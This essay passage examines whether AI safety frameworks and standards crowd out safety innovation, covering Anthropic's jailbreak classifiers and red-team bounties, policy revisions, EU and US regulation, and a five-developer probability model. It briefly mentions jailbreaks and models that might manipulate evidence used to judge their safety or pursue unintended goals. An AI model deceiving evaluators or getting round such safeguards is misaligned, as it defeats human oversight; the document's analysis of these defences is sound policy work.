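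For misuse, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The policy listed seven criteria, including monitoring, rapid repair, and red-teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. It did not prescribe a technology, and a footnote left open how many hours of red-teaming were enough.

The main obstacle was the jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to give answers it would normally refuse. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, because a novice making a weapon would need help with most of the many steps involved. In October 2024, while its models were still below the threshold, the company published a non-binding plan for four layers of defence (Anthropic, 2026). One layer was a set of classifiers, smaller models that would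 check users' prompts and the main model's answers as they appeared.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the classifiers of that name. The researchers listed permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of each kind, which the researchers varied by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They trained the classifiers on these examples. When a new threat appears, they can change the list and generate new examples instead of collecting them by hand.

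Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. One apparent success came from a software error that let part of an answer through after the classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computation.

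Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold requiring them, though it had not established that it had. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says that acting early let the company refine the safeguards before it needed them. The classifiers used as part of these safeguards at first covered only biological weapons.

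Research continued after the company met the framework, though it should have slowed if the framework had worked like a pass mark. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for ways past their colleagues' system and found two kinds of attack that it handled badly. They replaced the separate checks on prompts and answers with one classifier that checks both together. Red-teamers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the old one. The new rate is about half the old one, but if the two systems were equally strong, the new one would still do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time.

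The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the old system, so the researchers added a lightweight first check that reuses the main model's internal calculations and passes only suspicious conversations to the new classifier. The final design used one-fortieth of the compute that the new classifier needed on its own, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak for it in 1,700 hours of testing.

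Anthropic would have had good reasons to do some of this work without any framework, because customers dislike unnecessary refusals and computing is expensive. The search for new attacks is better evidence of continuing safety work than the savings are, since a company gets no immediate commercial gain from finding a flaw in its own product.

### Whether the framework made the difference

Anthropic (2026) reviewed two and a half years of the policy and concluded that it "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", giving the classifiers as its example. Sharma and colleagues also note that they did their work under the policy's commitments. A company's verdict on its own policy is weak evidence, but this one is a little more credible because Anthropic admits in the same review that other parts of the policy failed.

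Anthropic also reports that other companies have since introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons. They may have copied a method that would not otherwise have existed. But any company with models this capable in biology might have built such a classifier within a year or so, in which case the policy only affected which company did so first.

The two halves of ASL-3 offer a rough comparison within a single company. To guard against theft of model weights, the policy required Anthropic to align with the security industry's existing frameworks and extend them where necessary. The company introduced more than 100 new controls. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), many of them followed practices already established at other security-conscious organisations, but one was more unusual, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the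 weights. Because the weights are very large files, the limit would make copying them out slow and give the company more chance to notice.

So Anthropic mostly adopted existing methods where there were any, and developed its own where none worked. Adopting existing methods needn't be a loss, since a new way of securing laptops would probably protect the weights no better than the usual one. The wording of the policy may also have mattered less than the age of the two fields. Security engineers have been protecting files for decades, whereas few people had tried to stop a chatbot from helping terrorists develop biological weapons.

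ISO/IEC 42001 plays a minor part in Anthropic's ASL-3 report. The half on preventing theft mentions it twice, first in a list of certificates showing that the company follows existing guidance, and again in a passage on audits, where Anthropic promises regular risk assessments in line with the standard. The table linking each safeguard against misuse to a criterion in the company's policy doesn't mention it. This suggests that the certificate neither prompted Anthropic to develop its misuse classifiers nor hindered that work.

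In its own safety framework, Anthropic named a particular hazard, required a result that existing methods could not deliver, and made the release of a valuable product depend on that result. ISO/IEC 42001, a generic standard, would allow a firm to do all of this but requires none of it. Larkfield could adopt a rule that no new version of its product goes on sale until outside testers have searched for 200 hours without finding a group that the product treats unfairly. Its engineers would then have a strong reason to invent their own tests before the testers arrived.

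Its certification auditor could then hold it to that rule, so a certificate and a company's own framework could support each other. Anthropic's policy provides a similar check outside certification, with a third party reviewing each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments.

IBM, which develops the openly available Granite models, says that its digital signatures and its stress tests against real-world threats go beyond what its certificate required. Most security professionals reported complementary measures of this kind, but IBM's description comes from an announcement meant to attract customers.

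### When a firm's own rules get in the way

A firm's own rules can also obstruct better methods. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed several shortfalls. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline because staff were still improving how they drew out the model's abilities. It had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy with tests it considered stronger, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

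These cases are minor, but they document a safety rule conflicting with a better safety test. Staff broke the rule in both cases, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A firm can't amend an international standard so easily. But the power to amend its own rules would also let a less careful company move any deadline that became inconvenient.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe another problem with strict thresholds. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause in development, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Power companies that risk fines for the faults they discover have a similar incentive. In May 2025, Anthropic did apply ASL-3 before it was sure it had to, but by then the safeguards were nearly ready and the company could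 afford them.

The threshold was also hard to measure. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are. A rule can create demand for a better test even when no one yet knows how to build one.

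### Rewriting the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release models that could do catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It separated the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone.

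The company said it made the change because its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had done little, and some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one firm to achieve. It also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

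Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to a more favourable view. They point out that a footnote in the earlier version already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, and that the rewrite left every existing safeguard in place.

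Two other changes show how a company that writes its own rules can adjust one just as it begins to matter. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed its standard for preventing theft of model weights so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. On 10 February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its framework replaced that threshold with a higher one.

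Anthropic published both changes, and it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same issues. But a firm that can loosen its own safety requirements has less reason to invent ways to meet them. The certificate gave no protection against this, because a certified firm sets its own risk criteria and can revise them. Larkfield could raise its acceptable gap in shortlisting rates from ten percentage points to fifteen, record its reasons, and pass its next audit. The main difference is that critics could object to Anthropic's changes because they were public, whereas Larkfield's customers might never find out about its change.

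Version 3.0 replaced the old pledge with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which the company grades itself. Some of the goals are explicitly about finding new methods. Anthropic wants to find jailbreaks more effectively than the hundreds of participants in its reward programme do, and to investigate unconventional ways of securing its models. Within six weeks, it reported that it had met its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet because the project doesn't have to succeed.

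Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. Its researchers had built better ones by then, so the commitment sets a minimum without requiring further improvement. If the threat of a blocked release drove the original research, new safeguards should appear less often under the roadmap than they did between 2023 and 2025. It is too early to tell, and a slower pace could also mean that the remaining problems are harder.

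### Hazards without a threshold

A threshold prompts research only on hazards that the developer thought to name. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework both listed cybersecurity and autonomy among the capabilities to watch. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force from 8 July 2026, has a threshold for systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. It describes models that might manipulate the evidence a company uses to judge their safety.

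But that threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. If a test of a model's hacking skills damaged another company's computers, the harm would probably fall well short of that threshold. Williams and Freund also observed that version 3.0 removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as a capability under assessment.

A general management standard should be better at catching this kind of failure. Checking that a test environment is cut off from the internet requires only a procedure and someone responsible for following it. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is not limited to catastrophes, so it gives a developer a reason to look for smaller harms that its own framework leaves out.

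### Agents that do safety research

Crowding out depends on safety staff being short of time, and AI agents may be easing that shortage. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

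Extra labour would not necessarily go to exploration. In the effort model of Larkfield's safety team, doubling the team's capacity only produced more records for the auditor. AI agents would help if the audit had a pass mark and the agents could prepare the records needed to reach it. The team would then return to exploring for 28 hours a week, as it did before it had a certificate. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, a task that its security standard made more demanding.

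The failures in the experiment were also ones that researchers could already measure. Agents that are good at improving a known score make refinement easier, so managers may ask for more of it. Benner and Tushman's concern about measurable gains would then apply more strongly. At Larkfield, agents might narrow the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates every week while nobody asked about career breaks.

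Deciding which new idea deserves attention seems harder to automate. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score about 50%, and with only 92 pairs, the best model's result is barely distinguishable from that. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

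Audits may take up the time of the people who can make such judgements, since they often also approve risk assessments and explain them to the auditor. If agents draft thirty new tests a week and only one engineer at Larkfield can tell which are worth running, each afternoon she spends with the auditor leaves several tests unread.

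## What happens if AI developers converge on one template

If one developer drops an unusual test because of a framework, only that developer loses the test, but if every developer follows the same framework, they could all miss a hazard that it leaves out. How serious this risk is depends on how similar the developers' methods already are and on whether a discovery at one company reaches the others.

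### Similar headings, different tests

METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) listed what the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common. The 2025 edition looked for nine such elements in twelve companies' frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
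|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as outside oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Together, the twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%. Six contain all nine elements, while Cohere's contains four. The 82% figure slightly overstates the similarity, because METR built its list from the three earliest frameworks, which therefore contain every element. The other nine companies' frameworks contain 62 of 81 elements, or 77%, so the later companies largely adopted the same outline.

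Even when two frameworks both have a threshold, they can define a dangerous model differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the three leading developers' thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Developers also often rely on private tests, so outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

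Reports on individual models vary too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no developer's report met a standard set of criteria for describing chemical and biological tests.

So far, developers have converged on headings much more than on tests. Shared headings displace little safety innovation, since engineers at each company still have to work out how to detect a dangerous ability. There are some signs of closer convergence. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides sample text and placeholders that any developer can copy, although METR says elsewhere that its examples are only illustrative. METR has also piloted risk assessments with five large developers. An evaluator that works with so many companies can spread good methods quickly, but it might also overlook the same hazard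 at all of them.

### How the law pulls towards a template

Europe has the most detailed rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Enforcement of the Act's rules for these models began in August 2026.

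The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, requires each signatory to write its own framework with measurable risk tiers. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison signed this chapter, and only Google DeepMind's published framework listed manipulation as a hazard. The common list therefore required most of these signatories to assess a risk that their published frameworks had not listed.

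Signatories can still choose many of their methods. They must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. They can replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. Under a recital, alternatives that achieve equal or better results more efficiently merit "consideration for wider adoption". *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an industry paper on an earlier draft, had called for less prescriptive measures that focused more on outcomes.

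The chapter's definitions could either spread new methods or discourage them. "Best practice" means whatever developers accept as best at the time, and the "state of the art" goes beyond that. Since model evaluations must be at least state of the art, a better test at one company can raise the minimum for everyone. A developer might therefore publish a test so that its competitors have to run it too, or keep quiet about an expensive one to avoid having to run it on every future model.

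Open-ended requirements can also turn into checklists once companies ask what they mean. The chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for managing risk, and describes one arrangement presumed to be sufficient. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for this measure. This checklist probably does little to narrow the search for hazards, but a similar one for model evaluations would be more worrying.

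A developer that doesn't sign the code can comply with the AI Act through "alternative adequate means". According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the Commission expects such a company to show how its measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with those in the code, and may ask it for more information and more access to its models. Even a company that rejects the template may therefore have to describe its work in the template's terms.

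The AI Act refers to standards more directly for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requested to support a law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists it, a firm that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal duties it covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management for providers of high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect.

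If Larkfield sold its software in Europe, it could follow EN 18286 or prove compliance in its own way. Most firms of 120 people would probably follow the standard, since the alternative means paying lawyers to argue that their own approach is just as good. Frontier developers have no equivalent standard yet. When one appears, it will carry the same presumption of conformity, and the pull towards a single template will strengthen.

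American rules rely more on each developer's own framework. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers required topics, including thresholds and cybersecurity. Kodama and Chen explain that the framework is then legally binding and that each violation can cost the developer up to $1 million. The law doesn't prescribe the tests, but developers must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and accepted industry practices.

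Binding a company to its own promises gives its lawyers a reason to remove the ambitious ones, and auditing a company against its own procedures has the same drawback. Legislators had also planned to require independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement after opposition, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will now have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

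New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports than California's SB 53. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) finds that late amendments brought New York's law closer to California's. A company could therefore use much the same document in both states.

Federal proposals could standardise safety tests. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a regulator and government evaluations. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, an advanced model would need approval before release. If approval depended on passing a fixed set of government tests, developers would have a strong reason to prepare specifically for those tests.

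### Standards that change more slowly than models

A template loses less when it is easy to correct. The documents that govern AI work change at very different speeds.

| Document | How often it changes |
|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Five editions from 1987 to 2015, on average seven years apart |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No revision in almost three years |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Its drafters recommended regular reviews, such as every two years |
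| A signatory's own framework | The company must assess it at least every 12 months |
| Report on a signatory's most capable model | An update at least every six months, with some exceptions |

Anthropic's ASL-3 decision on biological weapons and its warning about automated AI research came nine months apart, a small part of the life of an ISO standard. A hazard list written in early 2025 might have described the weapons risk well but barely mentioned automated research.

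Standards bodies can move faster, but flaws may then take longer to fix. CEN and CENELEC announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a standard could skip its formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version, so the first could contain a flaw that somebody had already pointed out. EN 18286 entered consultation in late 2025 and became applicable about a year later.

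Late standards can also weaken the law. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay in preparing standards as one reason. The postponement gave firms that had waited for a template more time to operate without any method.

### Five developers and one hazard

Suppose five developers are looking for the same hidden hazard. Each uses its own method, which has a 30% chance of missing the hazard, and the methods fail independently. The chance that all five miss it is 0.24% (0.3⁵), and the chance that at least one misses it is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

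Now suppose the developers all adopt a better method from a shared template. It has only a 20% chance of missing the hazard, but if it does, every developer misses it. The probability that nobody sees the hazard rises from 0.24% to 20%, while the probability that at least one developer misses it falls from 83% to 20%.

Which arrangement is safer depends first on whether developers share their discoveries. If a developer that finds the hazard tells the others and they all repair their models in time, disaster happens only when no developer finds it, and independent methods are about 80 times safer. If developers keep their discoveries to themselves and a single unsafe model is enough for a catastrophe, the template is about four times safer. A model that helps someone release a dangerous virus might be such a case, since four developers with safe models couldn't prevent the harm from a fifth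 developer's unsafe one.

Sometimes it is enough for one firm to catch a problem, even if it doesn't share what it found. Suppose Larkfield and four competitors each sell hiring software that might mark applicants down for career breaks. If the firms test in different ways, a mother returning to work who applies to many employers has a good chance of being assessed by a fair system, but if they all use the same test and it overlooks career breaks, every system may reject her.

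In other cases, the harm is proportional to the number of unsafe products. On average, 1.5 of the five developers miss the hazard with independent methods, compared with one under the template. Average harm is therefore a third lower under the template, but when the template fails, all five developers miss the hazard together.

Sharing doesn't have to be perfect for variety to be safer, but it has to be fairly reliable. Let s be the probability that developers share discoveries and act on them in time, and suppose that one unsafe model is enough for a catastrophe. The risk with independent methods is

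0.0024s + 0.832(1 − s)

This risk falls below the template's 20% only when s is above about 0.76. If sharing works half the time, the risk is 42%, so the template is clearly better.

A larger industry makes sharing even more important. The European safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to five to fifteen companies. With fifteen independent developers, at least one will almost certainly find the hazard, but the probability that at least one misses it rises to 99.5%.

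The example also optimistically assumes that the companies' failures are independent. Safety researchers read the same papers and move between the same employers, and five teams with the same training may offer much less variety than five independent ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hazard is one nobody in the field would think of, while each developer's overall chance of missing it is still 30%. The probability that all five miss it is then about 10% instead of 0.24%, and sharing would have to work about 85% of the time, not 76%, for independent methods to be safer.

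Developers can also follow the template and keep their own methods. In the last two rows of the table, a developer misses a hazard only if both the template and its own method miss it.

| Arrangement | Nobody sees the hazard | At least one developer misses it | Average number that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own methods only | 0.24% | 83% | 1.5 |
| Template only | 20% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Template and own methods at full strength | 0.05% | 17% | 0.3 |
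| Template and weakened own methods, each missing 60% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.6 |

Using both the template and their own methods is better than using either alone, whether or not developers share what they find. Crowding out matters most in this case. If work on the template weakens the developers' own methods so that they miss the hazard 60% of the time instead of 30%, the probability that nobody sees it becomes 32 times as high. The probability that at least one developer misses it hardly changes, so a regulator who watched only for individual failures would see almost no sign of the problem.

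The combined rows also assume that the template and the in-house methods miss hazards independently. A hazard that the template misses is probably harder than average to find, so the benefit of using both would be smaller than those rows show.

### What happened when banks measured their own risk

The case for in-house methods assumes that firms want accurate answers. Banking is a good test of this assumption because regulators let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. Capital absorbs losses, and banks generally prefer to hold less of it. Under the international Basel II rules, a bank could hold less capital against a loan if its model estimated a lower risk of default.

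*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) studied loans by German banks, which introduced their own models of default risk at different times. Although supervisors had to approve the models, the banks' estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the banks' models defaulted more often than loans under the standard rules, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans made under their own models, which suggests they knew about the added risk.

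An AI developer faces a similar temptation when its own test decides whether it can release a profitable model, and it might get away with a flattering result more easily than a bank could. Banks make thousands of loans, so within a few years anyone with the data can compare predictions with defaults. Catastrophes that have never happened provide no such record. Anthropic's revisions of its own thresholds also show how much discretion a company has when it writes the rules.

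The best argument for a common template is that if all developers use the same measure to decide when they must add safeguards, no company can gain an advantage by choosing an easier one, and outsiders can compare the results. Anterola and colleagues argue that careful companies come under pressure when thresholds can't be compared, because a competitor can claim to have made similar commitments while moving faster. A template also helps weaker firms most, just as compliance most helped hospitals with immature security. A developer whose framework contains four of METR's nine elements has more to gain than one whose framework already contains all nine.

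But common rules can also mislead a whole industry. European rules let banks treat euro-area government bonds as risk-free and hold no capital against them. Many banks held Greek bonds when Greece restructured its debt in 2012, and they lost money together. A bank that doubted the rule could have held more capital than required, but the rule gave it no reason to.

The German banks' models measured a known risk, the chance that a borrower won't repay, and a low estimate saved the banks money. A Larkfield engineer looking for unknown hazards, such as groups that the software treats unfairly, has no official number to lower, though a lazy search might still make the product look better than it is. The banking evidence is therefore a reason to standardise the measurements that trigger costly duties. It is a much weaker argument against letting firms choose how they look for problems, and variety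 in those searches is the only protection against hazards that nobody has listed.

Banking regulators later combined the two approaches. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets the international rules, agreed that a bank's own models can't reduce the capital it must hold below 72.5% of what the common method requires. If the common method requires €100 million and the bank's model €55 million, the bank must hold €72.5 million. Banks can still use their own models, but they gain less from overly optimistic ones.

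### Templates that leave room for better methods

Anterola and colleagues propose a similar floor for AI. Developers would share minimum thresholds and a way of measuring them, and any company could set stricter thresholds. This is only partly feasible at present. For automated AI research, their proposed measure, based on the speed of AI progress, already fits the language of all three leading developers. For cyberattacks, they can calculate expected harm, but many of the inputs are illustrative values. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a figure. If a regulator required one anyway, it would be standardising guesswork, so developers' own methods are most valuable in biology for now.

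Another option is to regulate planning instead of methods. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compared rules that prescribe a technology, set a required result, or make firms plan for a risk. They argued that planning rules make most sense when firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and regulators can't easily measure results. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. ISO/IEC 42001 and California's SB 53 both take the planning approach. Planning rules leave plenty of room for new methods, but they also let a firm comply by writing a superficial plan and following it. Someone outside the firm has to be able to recognize such plans, and California dropped the audits that might have done this.

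Equivalence clauses let a firm replace a prescribed method with another that works as well. They would have helped the organisations in the security surveys that had to change passwords at fixed intervals under a tax standard. The European safety chapter has such a clause for security measures, but the developer must justify each substitution in its report to regulators. The clause works well when the objective is clear, such as preventing someone from copying model weights. It is much harder to prove that a new way of looking for unknown hazards is as good as the usual one, since nobody knows how many hazards there are to find.

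The first firm to use a new test also has to do the work of proving it. Suppose Larkfield needs three weeks to show that its paired-application test is as good as a prescribed statistical comparison, and the new test saves two weeks of work a year. A firm that expected the rules to change within a year wouldn't bother. If the regulator published the accepted proof, other firms could use the test without repeating that work, but Larkfield's competitors would then benefit from its three weeks.

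Customers stop asking questions once a supplier has a certificate, and neither planning rules nor equivalence clauses solve that problem. A certified minimum with graded credit above it might solve it. Larkfield would still need to meet the minimum, but customers could also see whether it had done more. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows what grading could look like, with 65 weighted criteria for twelve developers.

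But those criteria come from existing standards in AI and other high-risk industries, so a developer would get little credit for a method that no standard mentions. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument suggests that companies would then focus on whatever earns points. Giving some credit for valid hazards that a firm finds outside the official list would be safer. Graders would need to check that these hazards were real, or firms would soon submit many trivial ones. Graders would also sometimes have to give credit for the search itself, because a thorough search is useful even if it finds nothing.

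Faster revision helps most if it applies to the parts of a template that go out of date soonest. Standards bodies could keep the duties to plan and search for hazards stable, and move the lists and tests to an annex that experts revise several times a year. The drafters of the European safety chapter wanted a regular timetable, with emergency changes only in very rare cases, because companies need to know what the rules will be. Revising too often could itself crowd out innovation, if safety staff spent every month adjusting their documents.

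Who does the revising also matters. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness in how Europe develops its AI standards. If a few large companies write the annex, they may fill it with the tests they already run.

Sharing discoveries is especially valuable in the five-developer example, but current rules provide for only some of that sharing. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), officials may share these reports with other parts of government, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary. A competitor could therefore wait up to a year for a summary that may not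 contain the technical detail it needs.

The European code does somewhat better. Signatories must analyse the root causes of serious incidents. When they assess their own models, they must also consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, as well as information from the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office could pass a warning from one developer to the rest if confidentiality rules allowed it. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce the kind of fear of self-reporting found among American power companies.

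Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, whereas in the five-developer example the benefit came from sharing a discovery before any harm occurred. Signatories to the code recognise the advantages of sharing test methods, but nothing obliges them to send a competitor a new test. A confidential exchange run by a regulator or an independent evaluator could help, especially if it passed on a description of the hazard and left each developer to build its own test, because sharing one finished test would also spread its blind spots.

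Liability law affects whether firms want to make such discoveries. A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal claims if it meets certain conditions. If the only condition were a certificate, testing for career breaks would give Larkfield no extra protection, and a bad result could become evidence against it. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a better model because two of its defences require the firm to find the fault itself. One applies if the firm discovers a violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing. The other applies if the firm discovers it through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

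The SAFE AI Act, another proposal Transformer describes, would go further and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. Following a template would not be a defense, so developers would have reason to look for hazards the template omitted. They might also hesitate to write down what they found. Legislators could reduce that risk by lowering the penalty for companies that promptly reported a fault to the regulator and to other developers.
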